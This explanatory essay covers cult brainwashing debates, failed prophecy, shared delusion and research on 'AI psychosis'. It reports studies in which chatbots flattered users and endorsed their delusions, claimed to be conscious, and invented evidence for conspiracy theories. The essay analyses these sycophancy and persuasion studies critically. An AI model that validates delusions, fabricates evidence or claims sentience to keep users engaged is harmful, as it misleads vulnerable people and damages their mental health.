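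Neither side had ideal witnesses. Barker points out that supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, who condemned their groups much more than those who left on their own. Current members have good reason to say they chose freely. Critics called Barker a cult apologist, and she did attend church-sponsored conferences. But she obtained independent funding and a list of British members from which to choose interviewees at random, and her central figures come from counting who stayed rather than from asking people why.

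### What courts and psychologists made of it

A radical group kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patty Hearst in 1974, and she later took part in a bank robbery with her captors. Experts on indoctrination testified at her trial, but the jury gave her no leniency on the grounds of brainwashing, according to *Brainwashing and the Cults*, published by CESNUR, a research center that opposes the brainwashing theory.

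Hearst's captors locked her up, but *Psychiatric Testimony in “Cult” Litigation* (1987) describes civil suits by people who had joined groups voluntarily and claimed that "psychological captivity" had affected them much as kidnapping would have.

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) accepted a proposal for a task force on deceptive persuasion. The psychologist Margaret Singer, a leading proponent of the theory that cults use mind control, headed the task force. The APA's board on social and ethical responsibility rejected the finished report in 1987. The APA's *Memorandum* (1987) says the report "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" the association required. One outside reviewer called brainwashing a sensationalist explanation that did not explain anything. Another had some sympathy for the task force because it was working in an area where "no good,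 hard data exist".

The board rejected one report and said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Opponents of the theory have still cited its memorandum as proof that psychologists rejected the theory. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, from an organization that takes mind control seriously, treats that reading as an unproven allegation.

The association was just as hesitant in court. In February 1987 it signed a brief in a lawsuit by two former members of the Unification Church, David Molko and Tracy Leal, but it asked to withdraw the brief the next month, according to CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA*. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed Molko and Leal to sue for fraud because recruiters had concealed that they belonged to the church. Two years later, in the Fishman case, a federal judge in California refused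 to let Singer testify that Scientology had brainwashed a man accused of fraud. The judge found that scientists did not generally accept the theory as applied to cults. A plaintiff could thus do better by proving that recruiters had lied than by proving that they had brainwashed someone.

### When the flood did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretenses, along with several paid observers, to see what would happen when the flood did not come.

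Festinger and his colleagues expected some believers to become more enthusiastic after their prophecy failed. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance says that people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that contradict each other, and try to reduce the discomfort. A man who has given up his job to prepare for a flood could do this by admitting he was wrong, but that would be very painful. If his fellow believers support him, he can instead explain the failure away and start looking for converts. Every person he persuades makes the belief seem more plausible. The prediction applied only to people who were deeply committed, had made sacrifices that were hard to undo, and had other believers around them.

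Their book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), reports that the group had made little effort to recruit and had turned away most reporters. In its account, after the saucers failed to arrive, Martin received a message early on December 21 that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. She and her followers then contacted the newspapers themselves.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) challenges nearly every part of this account, using the researchers' own notes, which had been sealed in Festinger's archive. Martin and her followers had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of the group's most important members, had sent a letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine printed it in September. On December 18, three days before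 the expected flood, Riecken himself wrote that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

The book also interpreted similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counted this as part of a period with little recruiting. When she did much the same with an Air Force sergeant on December 18, after the first saucer had failed to appear, the book presented it as an example of how hard the group was now working to recruit.

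The researchers also helped cause the events they described. Martin's group believed Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers did not come, he mocked Martin's first attempted explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead said he had given up almost everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and then wrote the message explaining why there had been no flood.

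Laughead's words still vividly describe how sacrifice can sustain a belief. But he said them to comfort a man who was pretending to lose his faith, so they are poor evidence of what he would have done on his own.

The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Kelly found no defense of the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled. This absence is weaker evidence than the researchers' notes, because Martin or her followers might have left out an embarrassing failure even if she still had an explanation for it. Kelly grants that the group believed the new message for a few days, and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted.

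Other studies also give little support to the idea that failed predictions increase preaching. Researchers looked for this among a group of Pentecostals in 1962 and did not find it, and two studies found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed dates. Some scholars still argue that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that fall apart. One influential review cited five surviving groups, but two had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another.

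The claim that a plain refutation sends believers out to preach has lost its most famous example, Martin's group. The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on that example, since psychologists have tested it in many laboratory experiments. It also remains plausible that people who have sacrificed a lot find it harder to change their minds.

Martin kept her wider beliefs. Under the name Sister Thedra, she went on relaying messages from aliens and attracted new followers. When a prediction fails, then, people can stop believing in the date but still trust its source.

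The archive also shows how insincere agreement can reinforce a belief. One paid observer, Elizabeth Williams, gained the Laugheads' trust by inventing a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin heard about it and took it as independent confirmation. She could not tell that neither Williams nor the other observers believed in the flood.

### A madness shared by two

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), in which one person's delusion passes to another. They thought this required a forceful partner and a more passive one who lived closely together for a long time, cut off from other people. The delusion also had to be believable enough for the second person to accept, so it often involved fears or hopes that both already had.

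Suppose two sisters have lived together for twenty years and rarely see anyone else. The older one develops schizophrenia and becomes certain that the neighbors are poisoning the water. The younger one objects at first, but she depends on her sister, hears the story every day and has nobody else to ask about it. Eventually she stops drinking from the tap too. The older sister's illness produced the delusion, but the younger one may have acquired it in the ordinary way, by trusting the person closest to her.

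*In Search Of AI Psychosis* suggests that the second person in a shared delusion should seem less ill than the first. She would be less likely to hallucinate, speak incoherently or invent new delusions. The post also says that separating the two is usually enough to cure her, which has been the traditional view since the nineteenth century. Separation is sensible to try when one person is frightening the other.

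However, later psychiatrists also described second partners who kept the delusion after they were separated, and pairs who seemed to fall ill at about the same time. The younger sister might have been prone to psychosis too, since close relatives often share genes as well as a home. If she recovers in hospital after being separated from her sister, she may also have had medication, regular sleep and conversations with other people, and nobody can tell from one such case which of these helped.

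Nearly everything known about shared delusion comes from case reports of one or a few households. Doctors tend to publish cases that surprise them or fit the textbook pattern. They are unlikely to hear about a woman who half believed her sister for a month, then moved out and forgot about it. They also cannot count the people who live with a deluded relative and never come to share the delusion. The reports are good evidence that a delusion can pass between people, but they cannot establish how often this happens or how well separating those people works as a treatment. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association stopped listing shared psychotic disorder as a separate diagnosis.

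### One person and a chatbot

Someone who talks mainly to a chatbot is in some respects like the younger sister. She has one companion, hears from it every day, and may have few other people to check its claims with. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* notes that other people usually argue with a strange idea or politely change the subject. A person who gets neither response, whether from a sister or a chatbot, loses an ordinary way of finding out that she is wrong.

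Unlike the younger sister, who did not come up with the idea of the poisoned water, a chatbot user usually supplies the first idea, or at least a hint of it, as Brooks did with his remark about physics. The blog post proposes that the chatbot then returns the idea in a slightly stronger form, the user builds on that, and this repeats until the user is convinced. Some researchers have simulated this exchange under the name "technological folie à deux". In the traditional cases it is fairly clear who started the delusion, but a chatbot user is partly its source and partly the person who adopts it.

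Unlike a chatbot, the older sister is certain and wants to be believed. Her belief about the water survives an argument, and she may be angry or hurt if her younger sister drinks it. A chatbot has no fixed belief of this kind, so it may drop the theory when the user asks a neutral question in a new conversation. For the same reason, it can go along with whatever the user adds to the theory, while a deluded sister would insist on her own version.

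If a chatbot put an idea into the head of someone who was otherwise well, taking the chatbot away might be enough to end the belief, as with the younger sister. If the user was already becoming ill, he is in the position of the older sister, whose delusion would not end just because her sister moved out. A quick recovery after someone stops using a chatbot is therefore some evidence that the chatbot was sustaining the belief, but only weak evidence if he also started sleeping, taking medication or seeing his family again that week.

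## How a chatbot conversation strengthens a belief

Suppose a man notices that the light on his smoke alarm blinks while he is on the phone, and wonders whether his landlord is listening to him. A neighbor would probably tell him that smoke alarms blink all day, but he asks a chatbot. It praises him for noticing, explains that a small microphone would fit inside an alarm, and suggests that he write down when the light blinks. By bedtime his list has forty entries. Several were during phone calls, as would happen with any smoke alarm that blinks all day. When he pastes the list into the conversation, the chatbot finds a pattern in it.

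Each of these steps is small, but by midnight they are discussing what the landlord wants, though nobody has opened the alarm.

### From one reply to a thousand

A chatbot runs on a language model, software that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. For every reply, the model receives the conversation so far, plus some hidden instructions from the company, and continues the text. That text now includes the man's suspicion and the chatbot's agreement. If the two have treated the microphone as real for the last twenty messages, another message that does so is a natural continuation, and a remark about how smoke alarms work would be an abrupt change.

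A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, point out that the original ChatGPT had room for about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a window about thirty times as large, and some later models have far larger ones. Several chatbots also save details about a user and use them in new conversations. A chatbot can therefore keep track of a user's theory for months, when it would once have lost it within the hour.

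Some users carry a theory from one conversation to the next by copying text between them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The user pasted the message into one new conversation after another, revising it along the way, and the chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

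Augustin and colleagues call the whole process an "amplification spiral", a term they took from people who had been through it. They propose that three chatbot behaviours combine to produce it. One is linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot adopts the user's words and sentence patterns. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the chatbot adapted mostly to the first message, while users gradually shifted towards the chatbot's style.

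Another is what they call hyperpersonalized generation, meaning that the chatbot makes up new material from the user's own life and ideas. One man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The woman who grew suspicious of a chewing-gum ingredient was reading web pages by people who had never heard of her, so nothing in them was drawn from her own life.

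The third habit is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate the user whether or not the user is right. Augustin and colleagues suspect it matters most. They present the spiral as a hypothesis. There is some evidence for each habit separately, but nobody has shown that the three combine to produce delusions. The hypothesis also does not explain why most users of the same chatbots are unaffected.

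### Why chatbots learn to agree

Companies usually train a chatbot in two stages. The model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. Then people score its replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more replies like the ones that scored well. For the second stage, companies often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) favors agreement. People prefer information that supports what they already think and conclusions that comfort them. A rater may therefore give a reply a high score because it is accurate or because it agrees with them, and the score doesn't show which. The company wants replies that serve people well, but it trains the model on these scores as a stand-in, so the model gets better at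 whatever earns a high score, including agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes sycophancy mathematically in an idealized case with unlimited data and perfect optimization. It traces the problem to human preferences, which training then amplifies. If that is right, collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same preference for agreement. Companies could instead rely partly on written rules or on feedback from other AI models.

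Training a chatbot to be kind can have a similar effect. Dohnány and colleagues describe an experiment in which chatbots trained to sound more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give wrong information and endorse users' mistakes.

Companies may also have a commercial motive for making chatbots sycophantic, since users tend to spend more time with a chatbot that agrees with them. Moore and colleagues note that companies often say they do not try to maximize the time people spend on their products. Even if that is true, the ratings alone would push their chatbots toward sycophancy.

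Researchers link these cases to GPT-4o more often than to any other model. According to Nicholls and colleagues, few people reported delusions associated with it until about a year after its release, when updates had made it more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew one of those updates in 2025 after heavy criticism and retired the model in 2026. Bergson and colleagues also found many cases in their patient records after GPT-4o came out, but they caution that their study cannot establish the cause. Doctors and journalists were paying more attention by then, which would increase the number of reports even if nothing else had changed.

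Flattery may not be the main problem with sycophancy, though people often use the word to mean flattery. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of a user's delusion and found that the two did not reliably go together. Some of the most harmful replies contained no praise. A dry technical answer about the range of hidden microphones would do more to convince the man with the smoke alarm than telling him he is brilliant, because the answer presupposes that there is a microphone.

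### Clinicians rate single answers

The simplest way to test a chatbot is to send it a worrying message and have a clinician judge the answer. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) did this with three versions of ChatGPT on August 28 and 29, 2025. They wrote 79 messages that expressed psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion, grandiosity or disorganized thinking, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and wording. Two clinicians independently rated how appropriate the 474 answers were.

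All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that with the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high as for ordinary messages. With GPT-5, then the default for paying users, they were nine times as high. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* gives a lower figure, and it is not clear why the two reports differ. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as safer, did not differ statistically from GPT-4o.

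These ratios don't measure how often ChatGPT answered badly. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of ordinary messages got a poor answer, odds 43 times as high would mean 47% of psychotic messages did. If 0.1% of ordinary messages did, about 4% of psychotic messages would have. But the researchers, who had the ratings, considered the rate unacceptable for clinical or public health purposes.

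The clinicians rated the answers but did not assess their effect on anyone. A reader's belief might stay the same whether the answer was poor or good. Each message also stood alone rather than following a long conversation like Allan Brooks's.

### The same history in five chatbots

Nicholls and colleagues tested how a chatbot's replies change over a long conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, and talked to GPT-5 through the ordinary ChatGPT website in September 2025. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation and that he had special powers over it. The chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of "evidence".

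The researchers then gave this transcript to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side of it, and followed it with a test message. In one message, Lee wanted to stop taking his psychiatric medication, and in another, he wanted to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. For comparison, the researchers also sent most of the messages twice more, once with only the first 50 turns and once with no history. Human raters scored the replies without knowing which model had written them. They gave each reply a score from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky behavior, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and on several kinds of safe behavior, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help.

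| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer delusional history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change, but risky from the start |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose and risk fell slightly |

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. At first it denied having emotions or consciousness, but after the full transcript it described itself as "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro often gave Lee protective advice without questioning the simulation. With half the history, it told him to keep taking his mood stabilizers, but only because they would preserve his ability to catalogue glitches. This protection is fragile because Lee could decide that Gemini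 had misunderstood the simulation and stop taking them.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 treated the same transcript as a reason for concern about Lee. Claude typically stopped, said it was not Anima, apologized for going along with the story, and urged him to contact someone. When Lee asked GPT-5.2 for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, it refused and instead drafted a letter in which he told them he was frightened and needed help.

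With no conversation history, GPT-5.2 was sometimes more lenient and treated a delusional message as philosophy or metaphor. A test with single messages, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, could therefore make some models look worse than they would be in a long conversation, and others better. The results also suggest that a long conversation doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more likely to agree with a delusion. Companies seem able to train out most of this agreement, at least for the situations they anticipate.

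The researchers collected just one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. Lee was an actor, so the study can't show whether a real person in his state would have called a friend because Claude told him to. Since GPT-5 wrote the chatbot's half of the transcript, the study tests how a model behaves after a conversation has gone wrong. If Lee had been talking to Claude or GPT-5.2 from the start, the conversation might never have gone that far, or might have taken a different direction.

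### Nineteen people's logs

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose relatives reported it for them. They got many of the logs through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, listed 28 features to look for, and used a language model to check every message for them.

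In the paper's results, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, though its introduction puts the figure above 80%. The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots often restated what the user had said, extended it a little, and added that the idea could have enormous consequences.

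Every participant formed a friendly or romantic bond with the chatbot. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after messages with romantic content. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic. One participant started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

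These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the logs of 19 contented users, perhaps half of the messages would count as sycophantic, or perhaps 70% would as well. The definition of sycophancy is also broad. It includes showing understanding by summarizing what the user said, which good therapists do routinely. Moore and colleagues stress that their features cannot distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones. In a sample, the automatic labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time, but agreement was very poor for some features.

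### Who influences whom

If a user's and a chatbot's messages both become more delusional over a month, either could be influencing the other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two influences in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people that contained 390,447 messages. These are apparently the same people Moore and colleagues studied in their other paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

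Mehta and colleagues labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. The researchers then built a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of further ones, an effect that fades as the conversation goes on. They estimated each influence's initial strength and its half-life, which is the number of later messages the affected speaker sends before the influence halves. The last column of the table gives each influence's average accumulated strength as a multiplier of the odds.

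| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 messages | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 messages | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 messages | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 messages | × 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect mostly faded within a message or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had by far the largest accumulated influence, and it was on the chatbot's own later messages. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and for about a quarter of its messages, an earlier endorsement multiplied the odds of another by more than seven.

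This fits how chatbots work, because each reply continues a text that includes the chatbot's earlier replies. Even if the man with the smoke alarm has second thoughts, the conversation still contains a dozen messages in which the chatbot discussed the microphone. The effect of those earlier messages may also explain why starting a new conversation helped Brooks.

But the evidence that chatbots changed what users believed is weaker than it looks. Mehta and colleagues found that their model predicted users' messages significantly better when it took the chatbot's earlier messages into account, but they acknowledge that something else could explain this. If a user and a chatbot spend fifty messages on a time machine design and then an hour on a cover letter, the delusional messages will cluster, and each will help predict the next because they share a topic. The labels also describe only what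 a message contained, and a person can write about a time machine more often without believing in it more firmly.

An experiment would settle the matter, but deliberately leading people into delusions would be unethical. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that disagreed with these users might not have left them much less deluded.

### Simulated users

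Researchers can simulate an experiment that would be unethical to run on people. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker and another play the chatbot. Every conversation opened with the worker saying that colleagues had not invited him to lunch and asking whether they were excluding him. The researchers varied how paranoid the worker was and gave the chatbot one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to openly paranoid. Each pair talked for ten turns, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message.

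Over 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The influence was similar in both directions, with coefficients of 0.37 from chatbot to worker and 0.45 from worker to chatbot. The experiment shows that such a loop can occur, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would encourage paranoia, because the researchers had told some of the chatbots to do so. The worker was also played by a language model, which is good at continuing a conversation in the tone it began in. A real worker might have talked to other people the next day and forgotten about it.

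*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) simulated chatbot conversations with two groups of Reddit users. The first was 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The comparison group was similar users who had never posted about mental health. A language model imitated each person's style from five posts and talked with a chatbot for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased steadily in the first group's conversations but stayed level or declined in the comparison group's, although the chatbots were the same.

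That supports the view that the user's starting point matters a great deal. Having the chatbot take account of how delusional the user's language currently was also substantially reduced the increase. However, some of the forums were about daydreaming and depersonalization, which are not delusions, and a program that imitates a troubled person's writing has no beliefs to strengthen.

### The arithmetic of agreement

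In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly logical person, not only a careless or unwell one, could talk themselves into nonsense this way. They simulate a user who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to weigh evidence. She is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe.

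Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks at random and reports accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
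4. The user revises her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the share of rounds in which the chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots in 2025. Their chatbot only supports what the user said last and never tries to convince her of anything in particular.

The effect of each reply is easy to calculate. If vaccines were dangerous, a report that pointed to danger would have a chance of 3/5. If they were safe, its chance would be 2/5. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by the ratio:

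new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

A report of safety divides the odds by 1.5 instead, so only the net number of confirmations matters. Someone who hears twenty reports of danger and eight of safety has twelve net confirmations of danger.

| Net confirmations | Confidence, starting at 50% | Confidence, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 92% | 10% |
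| 12 | 99.2% | 57% |
| 18 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 23 | 99.99% | 99.1% |

A user who begins undecided is more than 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe after 12 net confirmations. One who begins almost certain that they are safe needs only 23 to get there. None of these replies is dramatic. The first moves the second user from 1% to 1.5%, which she would hardly notice.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate. Each simulated user started out 50% sure of the false belief, and they counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure of it. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The share was already significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round out of ten, and it reached half when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round. The replies of a chatbot that is always sycophantic contain no information about vaccines, and whether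 the user moves toward the false belief or away from it depends on what she happened to say early on.

In another test, a chatbot made things up at random rather than to please users. It still misled some of them, but fewer, because what it made up did not depend on their opinions.

### Selected truths

Chandra and colleagues tested whether it helps to stop a sycophantic chatbot from inventing evidence. The chatbot could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. Fewer users ended up convinced of the false belief than when it could invent evidence, but the number still rose with the sycophancy rate.

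This happens because, with the same likelihoods, both pieces of evidence point to the truth in 36% of rounds (3/5 × 3/5). In the other 64%, at least one true piece supports the false belief, and a sycophantic chatbot will report it to a user who has just voiced that belief. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for the false belief only 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the true belief, the sycophantic chatbot supports the false one only when both pieces do, which happens 16% of the time.

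Which of these applies depends on what she says, which depends on what she already believes. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round but cannot invent evidence, more than half of its replies will support the false belief once she is more than about 71% sure of it. Below that threshold, the replies tend to bring her back to the truth, and above it they tend to take her further away. If the chatbot can invent evidence, the threshold is 50%, which is where she starts. The chatbot that cannot invent evidence is therefore safer, but a few unlucky rounds can still push her past 71%.

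Warning users also helps somewhat. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates from its replies how often it is. She was misled much less often. A chatbot that invented evidence in nearly every round misled her less than one that did so moderately often, because she noticed that it always agreed with her. A chatbot that selected true evidence to agree with her was harder to detect, and it misled her more than one that invented evidence. Brooks and other real users came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept using them.

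These four steps can happen without a chatbot. A woman who searches for "nuclear energy is bad" can get evidence that is true but one-sided, and so can a woman with obliging friends. If she says at dinner that her boss is out to get her, they accurately recall the times he was rude but leave out the time he covered for her. Chandra and colleagues similarly compare chatbots to yes-men around a powerful person, and to teenage friends who keep validating each other's worries until both are more anxious and depressed.

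*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional ideas, and that chatbots can now replace those searches. Some of the agreement these people get from a chatbot would otherwise have come from search results.

So in this model, chatbots strengthen a belief by the same mechanism as older routes. The routes can still differ in how often they select what suits the person, whether they make things up, and how many rounds they get through. Friends run out of stories and may see her once a week, so they could take a year to supply twelve net confirmations, which a chatbot can supply in one morning.

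That assumes the twelve replies count as twelve separate pieces of evidence, which is one of the model's biggest simplifications. The man with the smoke alarm might get the same argument in twelve different wordings, and a sensible person would count it once. The model also allows only two possible answers, gives every piece of evidence the same weight, and leaves the user unable to consult anyone else or end the conversation early. A 50% starting point is high for a fringe belief, though Chandra and colleagues report that starting with more confidence in the truth lowers the numbers without changing the pattern. They also count anyone who reaches 99%, even users who later change their minds.

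The model also leaves out affection, lost sleep and mental illness. Its user always responds to evidence. If twelve net confirmations raised her confidence from 50% to 99%, twelve contradictions would bring it back to 50%, but a person with a clinical delusion doesn't respond to evidence this way.

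## Conversation compared with reading and searching

Real people, unlike a simulated user, can get bored, spot a weak argument or remember what a friend told them. To measure how far a chatbot changes their views, researchers have to assign people at random to a conversation or to something else. Leung and Urminsky did this with single chatbot answers, which slanted opinions roughly as Google results did, but their participants couldn't reply. Other experiments have let people reply. Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years in a cult, so these experiments compare a conversation with a short text, small talk about pets, or a chatbot that argues the other side.

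### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. In most of the experiments, they told the chatbot it could invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

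The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. The rise and the fall did not differ significantly in size in either experiment, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average. But it produced more large changes in the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

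Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the chatbot might have lied to them, and had a second conversation in which its false claims were rebutted. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below where it had started. One participant had been 49% sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior, rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and ended at 10%. These results are encouraging, but the correction came within minutes from researchers who admitted the deception, whereas Allan Brooks had to find his own after more than two weeks.

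In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims. The case against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but the case for it now raised belief by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment. The researchers recruited each experiment's sample separately, so this comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

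True but selectively chosen facts misled people less than made-up claims did, but they still misled people, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. For example, a chatbot could tell a man who fears transmitters in his walls about the CIA's MKULTRA project and leave out that the project mostly used drugs.

The fourth experiment allowed four of the leading models at the time to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A person who suspected a theory was true could therefore end up more or less convinced of it, depending on which company's chatbot they used.

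Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against it cut the share who would post in its favor by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, and the increase was not reliable. People seem more willing to adopt a belief in private than to repeat it in public. This reluctance might slow the spread of beliefs people get from chatbots, but it would also give their friends fewer chances to object.

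None of the four experiments included a group that read about the theory instead of discussing it. They show that a conversation can raise belief, but reading a web page might have raised it as much.

### A conversation or a page

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, did include a group of readers. They ran one experiment days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analysis covered the 472 people in the first experiment and the 1,042 in the second who already suspected a plot. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, and the rest debated a chatbot on whether cats or dogs make better companions.

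The conversation about the shooting lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than the conversation about pets did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did. So the list lowered belief by only about one point more than the conversation about pets. Everyone got the same list, and someone who thought that Israel had killed Kirk might find nothing in it about Israel, whereas the chatbot started from a summary of the participant's own theory.

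But the conversation and the list differed in more than format. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade, whereas the list only presented information. People also spent about seven minutes talking, longer than most would spend reading 15 bullet points.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the conversation about the shooting, compared with three in the pet group and nobody in the list group. The researchers counted them as unchanged. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, the conversation's advantage over the list might disappear in the Trump experiment, but not in the larger Kirk experiment. The chatbot's information was also sometimes badly out of date, and in 34 conversations it told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

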